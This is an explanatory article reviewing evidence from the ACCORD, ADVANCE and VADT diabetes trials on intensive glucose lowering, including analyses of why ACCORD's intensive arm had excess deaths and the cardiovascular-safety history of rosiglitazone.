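An independent committee of ten people reviewed the results about every six months. After following the rising number of deaths in the intensive arm for several months, the committee concluded on 8 January 2008 that the harm outweighed any potential benefit. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which sponsored the trial, accepted its advice to stop. Patients learned of the decision on 5 February, 17 months before the planned end, and doctors moved those in the intensive arm to the standard target.

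Chance may have exaggerated the increase in deaths, but it's unlikely to explain all of it. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and Gerstein and colleagues did not adjust the p-value of 0.04 for the committee's repeated looks at the data. Trials stopped early because of an alarming effect also tend to overstate that effect. But death rates in the two arms began to separate after one year and stayed apart, and the excess was similar across subgroups. The hazard ratio for death was still 1.19 (1.03 to 1.38) at five years, though that figure includes the early deaths and so isn't independent confirmation. Gerstein and colleagues found no cause in their first analyses, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

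*Protective effect* finds that intensive treatment lowered mortality after adjusting for patients who switched treatment during the trial. Its statistical method, G-estimation, works only if the investigators recorded everything that influenced both the switch and the patient's risk of dying. That is a strong assumption for ACCORD, where doctors changed treatment in response to how patients were doing. The comparison by assigned arm deserves more weight because it doesn't need this assumption.

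### The absolute risk

The number of extra deaths from a 22% increase depends on how many people would have died anyway. In the intensive arm, 257 of 5,128 people died (5.01%), compared with 203 of 5,123 (3.96%) in the standard arm. That difference of 1.05 percentage points means about one extra death for every 95 people treated intensively for three and a half years. The uncertainty is wide, with a rough 95% interval running from one extra death per 54 people to one per 400.

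Observational data had predicted the opposite. Gerstein and colleagues cite studies in which each extra percentage point of HbA1c was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14% more deaths, after adjustment for other risk factors. The two arms differed by 1.1 points. If those associations were causal and took effect within the trial, the intensive arm would have had about 17% fewer cardiovascular events (1/1.18^1.1 = 0.83) and 12 to 13% fewer deaths. It had 10% fewer cardiovascular events, which is compatible with the prediction because the confidence interval extends to 22% fewer. The result for deaths is not compatible, because even the most favourable end of its interval is a 1% increase. Three and a half years may have been too short to show a benefit, since in UKPDS the fall in deaths became clear only in the ten years after the trial, but a delayed benefit would explain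 no change in deaths better than it explains an increase.

### Eyes, kidneys and nerves in ACCORD

The same observational studies would predict about 29% fewer cases of retinopathy or kidney failure in the intensive arm. By the time the intensive treatment stopped, 443 people in the intensive arm and 444 in the standard arm had developed kidney failure or needed laser treatment or surgery for retinopathy (Ismail-Beigi, Craven and colleagues, 2010, *Effect of intensive treatment of hyperglycemia on microvascular complications*).

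Earlier signs of damage did improve. Macroalbuminuria, the heavier of the two grades of protein in the urine, was 32% less common in the intensive arm. Intensive treatment prevented one case for every 82 people treated, and caused one extra death for a similar number. Blood tests of kidney function were slightly worse in the intensive arm during treatment, but this difference disappeared by the end of the study, and the rate of kidney failure was similar in both arms.

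By the end of the study, fewer people in the intensive arm had lost their ankle reflexes (hazard ratio 0.90) or their sense of light touch in the feet (0.85). These findings are plausible but fragile, because the staff who tested reflexes knew which arm each patient was in, and Ismail-Beigi and colleagues ran so many statistical tests that, by their own calculation, each round of analysis had a 54% chance of at least one false positive.

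ACCORD's retinopathy results came from a better test, a substudy of 2,856 participants in which graders who didn't know the patients' arms compared photographs of the retina from the start and from four years later. Progression meant a worsening of at least three steps on a 17-step scale, or laser treatment or surgery. Retinopathy progressed in 7.3% of the intensive arm and 10.4% of the standard arm. Of the 253 people with progression, 175 had only the change in the photographs, without laser treatment or surgery. Moderate vision loss, meaning three lines or more on an eye chart, was about equally common in the two arms of the substudy (16.3% and 16.7%). In ACCORD as a whole, it was slightly less common in the intensive arm, at 19.1% against 20.7% (p = 0.047). Lower HbA1c clearly protected the retina in this trial, and it may have preserved a small amount of sight.

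The substudy also showed that lowering glucose isn't the only way to slow retinopathy. ACCORD included each participant in a second randomised comparison, and for some this was between fenofibrate, a lipid drug, and a placebo, both taken with a statin. Retinopathy progressed in 6.5% of the fenofibrate group and 10.2% of the placebo group, a benefit about as large as that of the intensive glucose target.

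### After ACCORD

When doctors relaxed the target, median HbA1c in the former intensive arm rose to 7.2%, close to the 7.6% in the standard arm. The excess of deaths did not reverse, and by five years 7.6% of the former intensive arm had died, compared with 6.4% of the standard arm, according to NEJM Clinician.

The investigators then followed 8,601 of the participants in an observational study, ACCORDION, while their own doctors treated them. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) found no significant effect on MACE or on death from any cause at a median of 8.8 years. Cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher in the former intensive arm (confidence interval 3 to 39%). As people in both arms die of other causes, the ratio of deaths between the arms drifts towards one even if no later benefit offsets the early deaths, so the neutral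 result for all deaths doesn't mean that the early excess wasn't real.

Intensive treatment did have a lasting benefit for the eyes. The National Eye Institute's *Eye Study Underscores the Long-lasting Benefits of Controlling Diabetes* (2016) describes a reassessment of 1,310 participants about four years after the intensive treatment ended, when average HbA1c was nearly the same in the two groups (7.8% and 7.9%). Retinopathy had progressed in 5.8% of the former intensive arm and 12.7% of the standard arm. The size of that gap is uncertain because fewer than half of the people in the original eye analysis took part. The 5.8% is also lower than the 7.3% in the same arm four years earlier, so those who came back may already have had healthier eyes. Fenofibrate's benefit had disappeared three years after patients stopped taking it.

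### ADVANCE

ADVANCE, a trial of similar size that reached a similar HbA1c, found no excess deaths. *Intensive Blood Glucose Control and Vascular Outcomes* (the ADVANCE Collaborative Group, 2008) reports on 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes at 215 centres in 20 countries. They were at least 55 and had vascular disease or at least one risk factor for it. The trial set no minimum HbA1c, and the average at entry was 7.5%. The investigators excluded people who already clearly needed long-term insulin.

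Everyone in the intensive arm took gliclazide, a sulfonylurea, and doctors added other drugs as needed to reach an HbA1c of 6.5% or less. In the standard arm, doctors followed local guidelines. Servier, which makes gliclazide, was the main sponsor, but the investigators ran and analysed the trial independently. At the end of the trial, mean HbA1c was 6.5% in the intensive arm and 7.3% in the standard arm.

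After a median of five years, 8.9% of the intensive arm and 9.6% of the standard arm had died (hazard ratio 0.93, 0.83 to 1.06). Rates of major cardiovascular events hardly differed (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.84 to 1.06). The trial's main positive finding was a 14% reduction in major microvascular events. Nearly all of that reduction was in kidney disease, mostly macroalbuminuria, which developed in 2.9% of the intensive arm and 4.1% of the standard arm. Kidney failure or death from kidney disease was also rarer in the intensive arm (0.4% against 0.6%), but there were too few cases to rule out chance. Intensive treatment did not reduce retinopathy.

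Severe hypoglycemia affected 2.7% of the intensive arm and 1.5% of the standard arm, far lower rates than in ACCORD. Slightly more patients in the intensive arm were hospitalized for any reason (44.9% against 42.8%).

Part of the benefit in ADVANCE probably came from something other than lower glucose. Patients in the intensive arm averaged 31 study visits, compared with 11 in the standard arm, and their systolic blood pressure was 1.6 mm Hg lower. The investigators estimate that the blood pressure difference explains up to a quarter or a third of the 10% fall in the combined outcome of large-vessel and small-vessel events.

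### VADT

VADT was much smaller, with 1,791 American veterans, 97% of them men. Their diabetes had lasted 11.5 years on average, 40% had cardiovascular disease, and their HbA1c at entry was about 9.5%, the highest of the three trials. The investigators aimed for a 1.5-point gap between the arms and achieved it, with HbA1c at 6.9% in one and 8.4% in the other.

Giorgino, Leonardini and Laviola (2013), in *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*, summarise VADT's outcomes after a median of 5.6 years. The primary outcome combined MACE with heart failure, surgery for vascular disease, inoperable coronary disease and amputation for gangrene. Its hazard ratio was 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05). The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42). VADT had so few participants that this range includes both a modest benefit and a harm larger than ACCORD's. Severe hypoglycemia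 was clearly more common with intensive treatment, affecting 21.1% of that arm and 9.9% of the standard arm.

In a substudy of 301 participants, the investigators used CT scans to measure calcium in the coronary arteries, to gauge how much artery disease each person already had. Intensive treatment reduced cardiovascular events less in people who had more calcium. This suggests that lowering glucose late does little for arteries that are already diseased, though a substudy this small is weak evidence.

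### Taking the trials together

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 62 | 66 | 60 |
| Years with diabetes | 10 | 8 | 11.5 |
| HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c reached, intensive against standard | 6.4% against 7.5% | 6.5% against 7.3% | 6.9% against 8.4% |
| Median follow-up | 3.4 years | 5.0 years | 5.6 years |
| Hazard ratio, major cardiovascular events | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
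| Hazard ratio, death from any cause | 1.22 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Severe hypoglycemia, intensive against standard | 16.2% against 5.1% | 2.7% against 1.5% | 21.1% against 9.9% |

A simple pooled estimate averages the trials' hazard ratios on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For major cardiovascular events (with VADT's broader definition), the result is 0.91, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.99. This is just statistically significant, although no single trial's result was. For death from any cause, the pooled estimate is 1.02 (0.92 to 1.12), or no effect. That average isn't very informative, however, because the trials' results for deaths differ by more than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.05). It combines one trial with more deaths and a larger one with slightly fewer.

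Published pooled analyses found similar results. Giorgino and colleagues describe the largest available to them, by Boussageon and others, which covered 13 trials and 34,533 patients. It found no significant effect on deaths from any cause or from cardiovascular disease, and a 10% reduction in microalbuminuria. Other pooled analyses found 15 to 17% fewer non-fatal heart attacks and again no effect on deaths. Supporters of tight control emphasise the reduction in heart attacks. Sceptics answer that the relative reduction was larger in ACCORD, yet amounted to only one fewer heart attack per hundred people over three and a half years, and that tight control caused more episodes of severe low blood sugar in every trial.

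Intensive treatment modestly reduced non-fatal heart attacks and also reduced early signs of kidney damage. In ACCORD, retinopathy on photographs improved as well. Deaths did not fall significantly in any of the three trials, and they rose significantly in one, ACCORD. There was also no significant reduction in strokes in ACCORD, laser treatment for the eyes, or kidney failure. Severe hypoglycemia roughly doubled in ADVANCE and VADT and tripled in ACCORD. Patients also gained more weight with intensive treatment in ACCORD and ADVANCE.

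*Glycemia and Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* notes that, with longer follow-up, none of the three trials showed a cardiovascular legacy effect like those of the DCCT and UKPDS.

### How the trials differed

The intensive arms of ACCORD and ADVANCE reached almost the same HbA1c, 6.4% and 6.5%, but the trials had different results for deaths. The HbA1c level alone therefore can't explain the difference.

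ACCORD and ADVANCE lowered HbA1c in different ways. ACCORD's patients started with higher HbA1c, and intensive treatment cut their median by 1.4 points within four months. ADVANCE's patients needed a drop of only about one point. The trial's suggested protocol was to raise the dose of gliclazide, then add or increase other tablets in turn, then start insulin with one long-acting dose before adding any mealtime injections. By the end, 40.5% of ADVANCE's intensive arm took insulin, compared with 24.1% of the standard arm. ACCORD's intensive arm used more of every class of drug than its standard arm, often in combination. Patients in the intensive arm weighed on average only 0.7 kg more than those in the standard arm in ADVANCE, but about 3 kg more at three years in ACCORD.

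About 88% of ACCORD's participants also took a statin, compared with fewer than half of ADVANCE's. When most patients already take drugs that prevent heart attacks, fewer heart attacks remain for lower glucose to prevent.

The effect of intensive treatment might also depend on the patient's own risk. In ACCORD, people who had never had a cardiovascular event, and people whose HbA1c started at 8.0% or below, seemed to have fewer cardiovascular events on intensive treatment. But the evidence for these subgroup differences was weak (p = 0.04 and 0.03, among 15 tests), and the excess of deaths did not vary in the same way. In ADVANCE, intensive treatment showed no sign of harming the blood vessels of patients whose starting HbA1c was similar to that of ACCORD's participants, which counts against the idea that a high starting level alone made it dangerous.

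The trials differed in their patients, in how fast they lowered blood sugar and in the drugs they used, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. No trial randomised patients to fast or slow lowering, or to two drugs or five.

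## Why did more people die in ACCORD's intensive arm?

Nobody has established the cause. People in the intensive arm had a faster fall in HbA1c, took more drugs and more insulin, gained more weight and had more severe hypoglycemia than people in the standard arm. The randomised comparison suggests that this combination raised the death rate, but it can't show which part was responsible. The investigators have since tested most of the parts separately. About three quarters of the excess deaths were cardiovascular, so most of the proposed mechanisms involve the heart and arteries.

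Nearly all of these later analyses are weaker evidence than the trial itself. Random assignment makes the two arms alike at the start, but testing whether hypoglycemia killed people requires regrouping them by something that happened afterwards. Suppose a man with an undiagnosed cancer loses his appetite, takes his usual insulin, has a severe low and dies of the cancer six months later. The data will link the low to the death, although the cancer caused both. Gerstein and colleagues warned in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* that, because doctors in ACCORD kept adjusting treatment to each patient's condition, such analyses were unlikely to clearly identify or rule out a cause.

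### Severe hypoglycemia

Severe hypoglycemia was the obvious possible cause, because it was three times as common in the intensive arm and could plausibly kill. Adrenaline released during an episode speeds up the heart, raises systolic blood pressure and lowers potassium in the blood. Together these changes lengthen the time heart muscle needs to reset electrically after each beat, seen on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval. A long QT interval makes a fast, disordered heart rhythm more likely, which can cause sudden death.

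Low glucose also makes blood clot more easily. Ferhatbegović, Bećirović and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* that this effect can last up to seven days after an episode in people with type 2 diabetes. They also report that the QT interval can stay prolonged for an hour after glucose recovers.

The evidence in patients is more limited. *Cardiac implications of hypoglycaemia in patients with diabetes* (Hanefeld, Duetting and Bramlage, 2013) describes a study of 19 people with type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease who wore a glucose sensor and a heart monitor at the same time. The sensors recorded 54 episodes of low blood sugar, 26 of them with symptoms. Ten of those 26 came with chest pain, and four of the ten with an abnormal heart tracing. The review nevertheless concludes that nobody had documented a causal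 link between a hypoglycemic episode and death, and adds that some researchers think the effect on the QT interval is modest.

Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010) ran the main test of the link between severe hypoglycaemia and death in ACCORD. *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes* covers 10,194 participants, 451 of whom died. People who had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia, meaning low blood sugar that required someone's help, died at a higher rate afterwards. In the intensive arm, the annual death rate was 2.8% among people who had had such an episode and 1.2% among those who had not. In the standard arm, the rates were 3.7% and 1.0%. But 377 of the 451 people who died had never reported an episode.

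Bonds and colleagues then estimated how many deaths severe hypoglycemia could explain if it caused all the extra risk among people who had it. The share of deaths it would explain is v(RR − 1) / [v(RR − 1) + 1], where v is the proportion of people who had an episode and RR is their risk of death relative to everyone else's. In the intensive arm, v was 0.16 and RR about 1.39, which gives roughly 6% of 254 deaths, or 15. The paper's figure for the standard arm is 10, so severe hypoglycemia could explain 5 of the 57 extra deaths. Applying the formula to the paper's counts gives about 12 for the standard arm, which would reduce the number explained to 3.

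Clinicians with expertise in diabetes also reviewed the deaths without knowing which arm each person had been in. Of the 431 deaths they had enough information to judge, they considered hypoglycemia an unlikely contributor in 389, a possible one in 38, a probable one in three and a definite one in a single death, in the intensive arm. The timing didn't suggest a direct link either. Of the 74 people who had a severe low and later died, six died within 30 days of their last episode, three in each arm.

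Although more people died in the intensive arm overall, the annual death rate among people who had needed medical help for low blood sugar was 2.8% in that arm and 4.9% in the standard arm (hazard ratio 0.55, 0.31 to 0.99). This doesn't mean that intensive treatment protected them, because severe lows tended to have different causes in the two arms. Doctors in the standard arm usually cut back treatment when a patient reported a reading below 70 mg/dL, so a severe low there was often a sign of some underlying illness. In the intensive arm, where the protocol tolerated mild lows, more of the severe ones were caused by the treatment itself.

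A rough calculation shows that this explanation fits the death counts. In the standard arm, 175 people needed medical help for a low, and 17 of them died. In the intensive arm, 528 people needed such help. Suppose 175 of them were as ill as the standard-arm group, and the other 353 had lows only because of treatment and died at the same rate as people in the intensive arm who never needed help for a low (4.8%). That predicts 17 + 17 = 34 deaths, the number that occurred. Other assumptions could produce the same total, but the data are consistent with treatment-caused lows adding no deaths.

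Studies outside ACCORD also suggest that severe hypoglycemia is partly a marker of poor health. Ooi, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes*, followed 27,932 patients at a Taiwanese hospital. After adjustment for age and sex, those who had gone to the emergency department with hypoglycemia had a 63% higher death rate than those with no recorded hypoglycemia. Also adjusting for other diseases, drugs and laboratory results reduced this to 18%, and level 1 and level 2 hypoglycemia then carried no extra risk. In ADVANCE, as Ferhatbegović and colleagues point out, people with severe hypoglycemia also had more respiratory, digestive and skin disease, which a disturbed heart rhythm would not cause.

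Some evidence does support a causal role for severe hypoglycemia. In VADT, people who had had a severe episode in the previous three months had more cardiovascular events, which is the timing a causal effect would produce. Ferhatbegović and colleagues treat the DCCT as a strong counterargument, since severe hypoglycemia rose there without an increase in cardiovascular events, but a trial in young people with mostly healthy hearts is a poor guide to ACCORD's patients.

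Undetected lows remain a possible cause of some of the extra deaths. ACCORD did not routinely use continuous glucose monitoring, and doctors rarely knew patients' glucose levels when they died. Someone who died in bed from a rhythm disturbance during an undetected low would probably have counted as an unexpected cardiovascular death. Such lows may well have been more common in the intensive arm, where patients recorded an average of 1.2 finger-prick readings below 70 mg/dL in the week before a visit, against 0.3 in the standard arm. People with more of these readings did not have a higher death rate, but finger-prick tests leave most of the night unmeasured. Bonds and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to severe hypoglycemia "as it was measured in the study".

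### The level of HbA1c and the speed of the fall

An HbA1c near 6% may itself be dangerous for people with long-standing diabetes, or lowering it quickly may be. In the first four months, HbA1c fell more than twice as far in the intensive arm as in the standard arm. Rapid lowering could plausibly cause harm, because the nerve damage that can follow a steep fall in glucose sometimes affects the autonomic nerves, which help control the heart.

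Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, looked for both effects and found the opposite pattern. In the intensive arm, each additional point of average HbA1c during treatment was associated with a 66% higher death rate (confidence interval 46 to 89%), so people who averaged 8% died at about twice the rate of those who averaged 6.5%. In the standard arm, the increase was 14% per point and could have been due to chance. The intensive arm seemed to have more deaths than the standard arm only among people whose average stayed above 7%.

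The evidence also counts against the speed of the fall in HbA1c as the cause. Participants whose HbA1c fell further in the first year had a lower death rate after adjustment for other factors. In the intensive arm, people with a moderate or large fall died at about the same rate as people in the standard arm, and the extra risk appeared among those whose HbA1c barely changed. HbA1c had also nearly reached its plateau within a year, but Riddle and colleagues found similar death rates in the two arms for the first two years and twice as many deaths in the intensive arm in the third. Gerstein and colleagues had found that the death rates began to separate a little earlier, between one and two years.

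Miller, Bonds and colleagues (2010), in *The effects of baseline characteristics, glycaemia treatment approach, and glycated haemoglobin concentration*, studied severe hypoglycemia in the same way. A large early fall in HbA1c did not increase the risk, but poor control during the trial increased it in both arms.

These results don't show that reaching a low HbA1c protected anyone, because Riddle and colleagues compared people who differed in more than their HbA1c. If someone in the intensive arm was still at 8% after a year of frequent visits and added drugs, treatment had failed, perhaps because of severe insulin resistance, missed doses, depression or another illness, any of which could shorten life. Someone in the standard arm with a similar HbA1c of 7.5% was on target.

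Even so, the analysis is useful evidence against low HbA1c as the cause of the extra deaths. If low HbA1c had killed people, adjusting for it should have reduced the excess deaths. Instead, the hazard ratio for the intensive arm rose from 1.25 to 1.82. The intensive arm had lower HbA1c, which went with fewer deaths, so after adjustment the estimated harm from everything else about being in that arm increased.

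### Weight gain

The extra weight people gained in the intensive arm could also have shortened lives. The ACCORD investigator Byron Hoogwerf explains in *In reply*, a published response to a letter about the trial, that weight gain raises blood pressure, worsens blood lipids and probably increases markers of inflammation and clotting.

The first exploratory analyses found no link between weight change and the excess deaths. Riddle and colleagues later adjusted for weight gain or loss of more than 5 kg and for hypoglycemia that needed medical help. If either had been the main cause of the extra deaths, the adjustment would have moved the hazard ratio towards 1, but it was 1.25 with the adjustment and 1.22 in the original comparison. Blood pressure was also slightly lower in the intensive arm despite the weight gain, so weight gain is unlikely to have caused the deaths by raising blood pressure.

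### Insulin dose

Some researchers suspected that insulin itself contributed to the deaths. Its effects on cells could promote arterial disease, and people with high insulin levels died earlier in some observational studies. A patient whose body resists insulin might receive ever larger doses without reaching the target, and so suffer the side effects without the benefit. This would also fit the excess deaths among people whose HbA1c stayed high.

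Siraj, Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Insulin Dose and Cardiovascular Mortality in the ACCORD Trial*, tested this in 10,163 participants, followed for five years on average, of whom 328 died of cardiovascular causes. Doctors prescribed insulin at some point to 79% of the intensive arm and 62% of the standard arm. The average daily dose, counting people on none as zero, was 0.41 units per kilogram of body weight in the intensive arm and 0.30 in the standard arm. The results changed greatly with adjustment:

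| Adjustment | Hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, per extra unit of insulin per kg a day (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.83 (1.45 to 2.31) |
| Health and other characteristics at the start | 1.21 (0.92 to 1.60) |
| Also other trial assignments, severe hypoglycemia and weight change | 1.21 (0.91 to 1.61) |
| Also average HbA1c | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.49) |
| Also assignment to intensive or standard treatment | 0.99 (0.74 to 1.34) |

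Most of the association between insulin dose and death disappeared after the first adjustment, which used only information from before the trial began. Doctors gave more insulin to people who were already more likely to die, such as those with longer-standing diabetes or heart disease.

Insulin dose could explain only a small part of the excess cardiovascular deaths, even if the whole unadjusted association were causal. Doses in the two arms differed by 0.11 units per kilogram, which would give the intensive arm about 7% more cardiovascular deaths (1.83^0.11 = 1.07), but it had 35% more. This calculation assumes that risk rises smoothly with dose, so it doesn't rule out harm to a small number of people on very high doses. It also uses prescribed doses, and nobody knows how much patients injected.

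Better evidence comes from ORIGIN (Outcome Reduction with Initial Glargine Intervention), which randomly assigned 12,537 people with early type 2 diabetes or pre-diabetes to a long-acting insulin or to standard care. Hanefeld and colleagues report that the groups did not differ in cardiovascular events after 6.2 years, and that HbA1c was 6.2% with insulin, slightly lower than in ACCORD's intensive arm. Insulin therefore seems safe for the heart at the doses such patients need, but ACCORD's patients had had diabetes for twice as long.

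### Other drugs and combinations

Among the other drugs, people initially suspected rosiglitazone, a tablet that researchers had linked to heart attacks. Gerstein and colleagues found that differences in the use of rosiglitazone and other drugs did not explain the excess deaths. Slightly fewer people in the intensive arm took an ACE inhibitor, a blood pressure drug that protects the heart (69.7% against 71.9%), but that arm still had more deaths after adjustment for blood pressure and lipid drugs.

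Drug combinations are much harder to test. Gerstein and colleagues suggested that several classes of drug may have interacted at high doses without being detected. Six classes make 15 possible pairs and 20 possible sets of three, and only 460 people died, so most combinations would have too few deaths to analyse. Doctors also added drugs mainly when the existing ones had failed, so people on four drugs differed from people on two in ways that affect survival. This explanation has therefore been only weakly tested, and ACCORD's data probably can't settle it.

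### Vulnerable patients

Intensive treatment might have harmed only some kinds of patient. Subgroups defined by measurements taken before the trial have an advantage over the groups considered so far, because treatment was still randomly assigned within each subgroup. But there are many possible subgroups, and some will show a difference by chance.

In *Effect of intensive compared with standard glycemia treatment strategies on mortality* (2010), Jorge Calles-Escandón and colleagues compared how intensive treatment affected the risk of death in different groups of patients. The risk seemed to rise in people who started with an HbA1c above 8.5%, had a history of neuropathy or used aspirin, according to MDedge's *Intensive Glucose Control Mortality Analyzed*. Neuropathy could plausibly raise the risk because damage to the nerves that control the heart leaves it less able to respond to low glucose.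 The link with a high starting HbA1c fits the results of Riddle and colleagues, because those patients had to lower their HbA1c further to reach the target.

Aspirin is harder to explain. Doctors give it to people at high risk of heart attack, so its use may have been a sign of heart disease. But the excess of deaths did not vary with earlier cardiovascular events or across the other subgroups chosen before the trial. The investigators later found that intensive treatment raised cardiovascular deaths among people under 65 but not among older people, the reverse of what we would expect if general frailty explained the deaths.

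James Hempe and colleagues applied their haemoglobin glycation index to ACCORD and found the excess deaths among people with a high index. These people need unusually low glucose to reach a given HbA1c. At ACCORD's target of 6%, someone with an index of +1 relative to mean glucose would average about 97 mg/dL, which leaves little room above the hypoglycemic range. However, a high index usually goes with a high HbA1c, so this may be the same subgroup that Calles-Escandón and colleagues had already found. The mechanism also depends on hypoglycemia, so the deaths would have to come from episodes that the investigators didn't record.

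Pei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Glycemic control, HbA1c variability, and major cardiovascular adverse outcomes*, divided 10,052 ACCORD participants by how much their HbA1c varied during follow-up. A clustering algorithm grouped them using the standard deviation of each person's readings and the percentage of readings that showed a change of more than half a point. The hazard ratio for death with intensive treatment was 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) in the low-variability group and 2.20 (1.66 to 2.92) in the high-variability group. Pei and colleagues suggest that doctors could use variability to set targets, with an HbA1c of around 7.8% for the most variable patients.

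Treatment affected who ended up in each variability group. Intensive treatment usually made HbA1c steadier, and only 11% of the intensive arm fell into the high-variability group, against 21% of the standard arm. The 574 intensive patients in that group had unstable HbA1c despite close attention, so they were probably sicker or less able to follow their treatment than the 1,060 standard patients in the same group. Serious illness can itself make HbA1c unstable. The comparison therefore can't show that intensive treatment doubled anyone's risk. A doctor also could not know a patient's variability at the start of treatment.

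### Chance

The excess of deaths had a p-value of 0.04. If intensive treatment had no effect on deaths, about 4% of such trials would show a difference at least this large, and about half of those, or 2% of trials, would have more deaths in the intensive arm. ACCORD was one of three similar trials, and the probability that at least one of the three would show such an excess is about 6% (1 − 0.98³). The safety committee looked at the data repeatedly, which raises this probability further, so chance alone is an unlikely but possible explanation.

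Results from the other trials don't settle the question. According to Hanefeld and colleagues, cardiovascular deaths were 25% higher with intensive treatment in VADT and 12% lower in ADVANCE, but neither difference was statistically significant. It seems likely that chance exaggerated the excess deaths in ACCORD, which would help explain why each proposed cause accounts for so few of them.

### A low HbA1c, the push to reach it, and the treatment

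"Intensive control" combines a low HbA1c, the policy of adding treatment until HbA1c is low, and the particular drugs and doses used. There is fairly good evidence that the low HbA1c itself did not cause the extra deaths. Patients in ADVANCE and ORIGIN reached about the same HbA1c as ACCORD's intensive arm without extra deaths or cardiovascular events, and the ACCORD patients with the lowest HbA1c did not have the extra risk of death.

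The push to reach the target is a more likely cause. ADVANCE's patients needed a smaller reduction than ACCORD's, and ORIGIN's started at an HbA1c of 6.4%. In ACCORD, doctors were supposed to keep intensifying treatment for patients who didn't respond, and those patients died more often. In an editorial that Kalvaitis quotes, the epidemiologist Edward Boyko proposed investigating whether continuing intensive treatment in such patients does more harm than good. But the same pattern would appear if resistance to treatment were only a sign of poor health. Gerstein and colleagues' data also can't distinguish harm caused by the push from harm caused by the drugs, because patients who needed more pushing also received more drugs.

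A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning patients whose HbA1c remains above 7% on several drugs to either further intensification or a relaxed target. A second random assignment, between different drugs, would show whether the choice of treatment matters.

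## Can drugs that lower HbA1c equally have different effects on patients?

ACCORD couldn't separate the effect of a lower HbA1c from the effects of the drugs that lowered it. Trials that test one drug at a time come closer to doing so, and they show that drugs that lower HbA1c by similar amounts can have very different effects on heart failure, dangerously low blood sugar and death.

The reason is that drugs do more than lower glucose. A glucose-lowering drug may also change weight, blood pressure, cholesterol or the amount of fluid in the body, and HbA1c records none of this. A rough way to write it is:

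log of the hazard ratio = (slope × change in HbA1c) + effect of every other route

The slope is the same for every drug, but the last term depends on the drug, so HbA1c is a good surrogate for an outcome only if that term is small. The observational studies that Gerstein and colleagues cited put the slope at 18% more cardiovascular events per point of HbA1c. If that is right, a drug that lowers HbA1c by half a point should cut those events by about 8% (1/1.18^0.5 = 0.92). A side effect that raised them by 9% would cancel the benefit without changing the HbA1c result.

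### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, makes the body more sensitive to insulin by activating PPAR-gamma, a receptor in the cell nucleus that turns dozens of genes up or down. The FDA approved it in 1999 because it lowered glucose and HbA1c, and it was a very good drug by those measures. In ADOPT, a trial in newly treated patients, 15% of those on rosiglitazone lost control of their fasting glucose within five years, compared with 21% on metformin and 34% on the sulfonylurea glyburide. Annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006.

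The trials behind rosiglitazone's approval were too small to measure its effect on heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, therefore combined 42 randomised trials, 26 of them unpublished and from the company's registry. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 people assigned to rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 controls. The odds ratio for heart attack, which is close to a hazard ratio when events are this rare, was 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98). For cardiovascular death it was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74).

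The raw totals don't show the increase in heart attacks, with rates of 0.55% on rosiglitazone and 0.59% in the controls. This is because they mix trials with different risks and different proportions of patients on the drug. Many trials put two or three patients on rosiglitazone for every control. Nissen and Wolski correctly compared the arms within each trial and then combined the comparisons. Their odds ratio implies that the rosiglitazone groups had about 13 more heart attacks than the roughly 73 expected if the drug had no effect.

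Thirteen heart attacks is a small number on which to base a conclusion about a drug with billions of dollars in sales, as Nissen and Wolski acknowledged. Most of the trials had no central panel to check which events were heart attacks, and reclassifying three or four of the 86 would have made the result non-significant. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the result did lose significance when other researchers used different statistical corrections for rare events, although the estimates still suggested harm.

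A second pooled analysis the same year covered four longer trials with 14,291 participants. It found 42% more heart attacks and twice as much heart failure with rosiglitazone, but no increase in cardiovascular deaths, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of the drug class. In July 2007 an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk to the heart, then 22 to 1 that it should stay on the market.

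European regulators suspended rosiglitazone in 2010, and that September the FDA limited it to patients who were already doing well on it and those whose glucose other drugs couldn't control and who didn't want the related drug pioglitazone. FDA's *Updated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) to Restrict Access* (2011) reports that the number of Americans filling prescriptions for rosiglitazone roughly halved, from 235,500 in January 2010 to about 119,000 in October. From November 2011, patients could get it only by mail order from certified pharmacies.

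The FDA later reversed itself, mainly because of RECORD, the one large trial designed to test the drug's effect on the heart. RECORD randomly assigned 4,447 patients either to add rosiglitazone to metformin or a sulfonylurea, or to take metformin and a sulfonylurea together. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that after 5.5 years the hazard ratio for cardiovascular hospitalisation or death was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). For heart attack it was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), which is compatible with a modest benefit or with a larger harm than Nissen and Wolski had estimated. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drugs, and critics attacked how the investigators ran the trial. The FDA asked an independent group at Duke University to judge the events again, and *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that Duke's results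 confirmed the original ones. The FDA lifted the prescribing restrictions in 2013 and ended the whole risk programme in 2015 (FDA, 2015).

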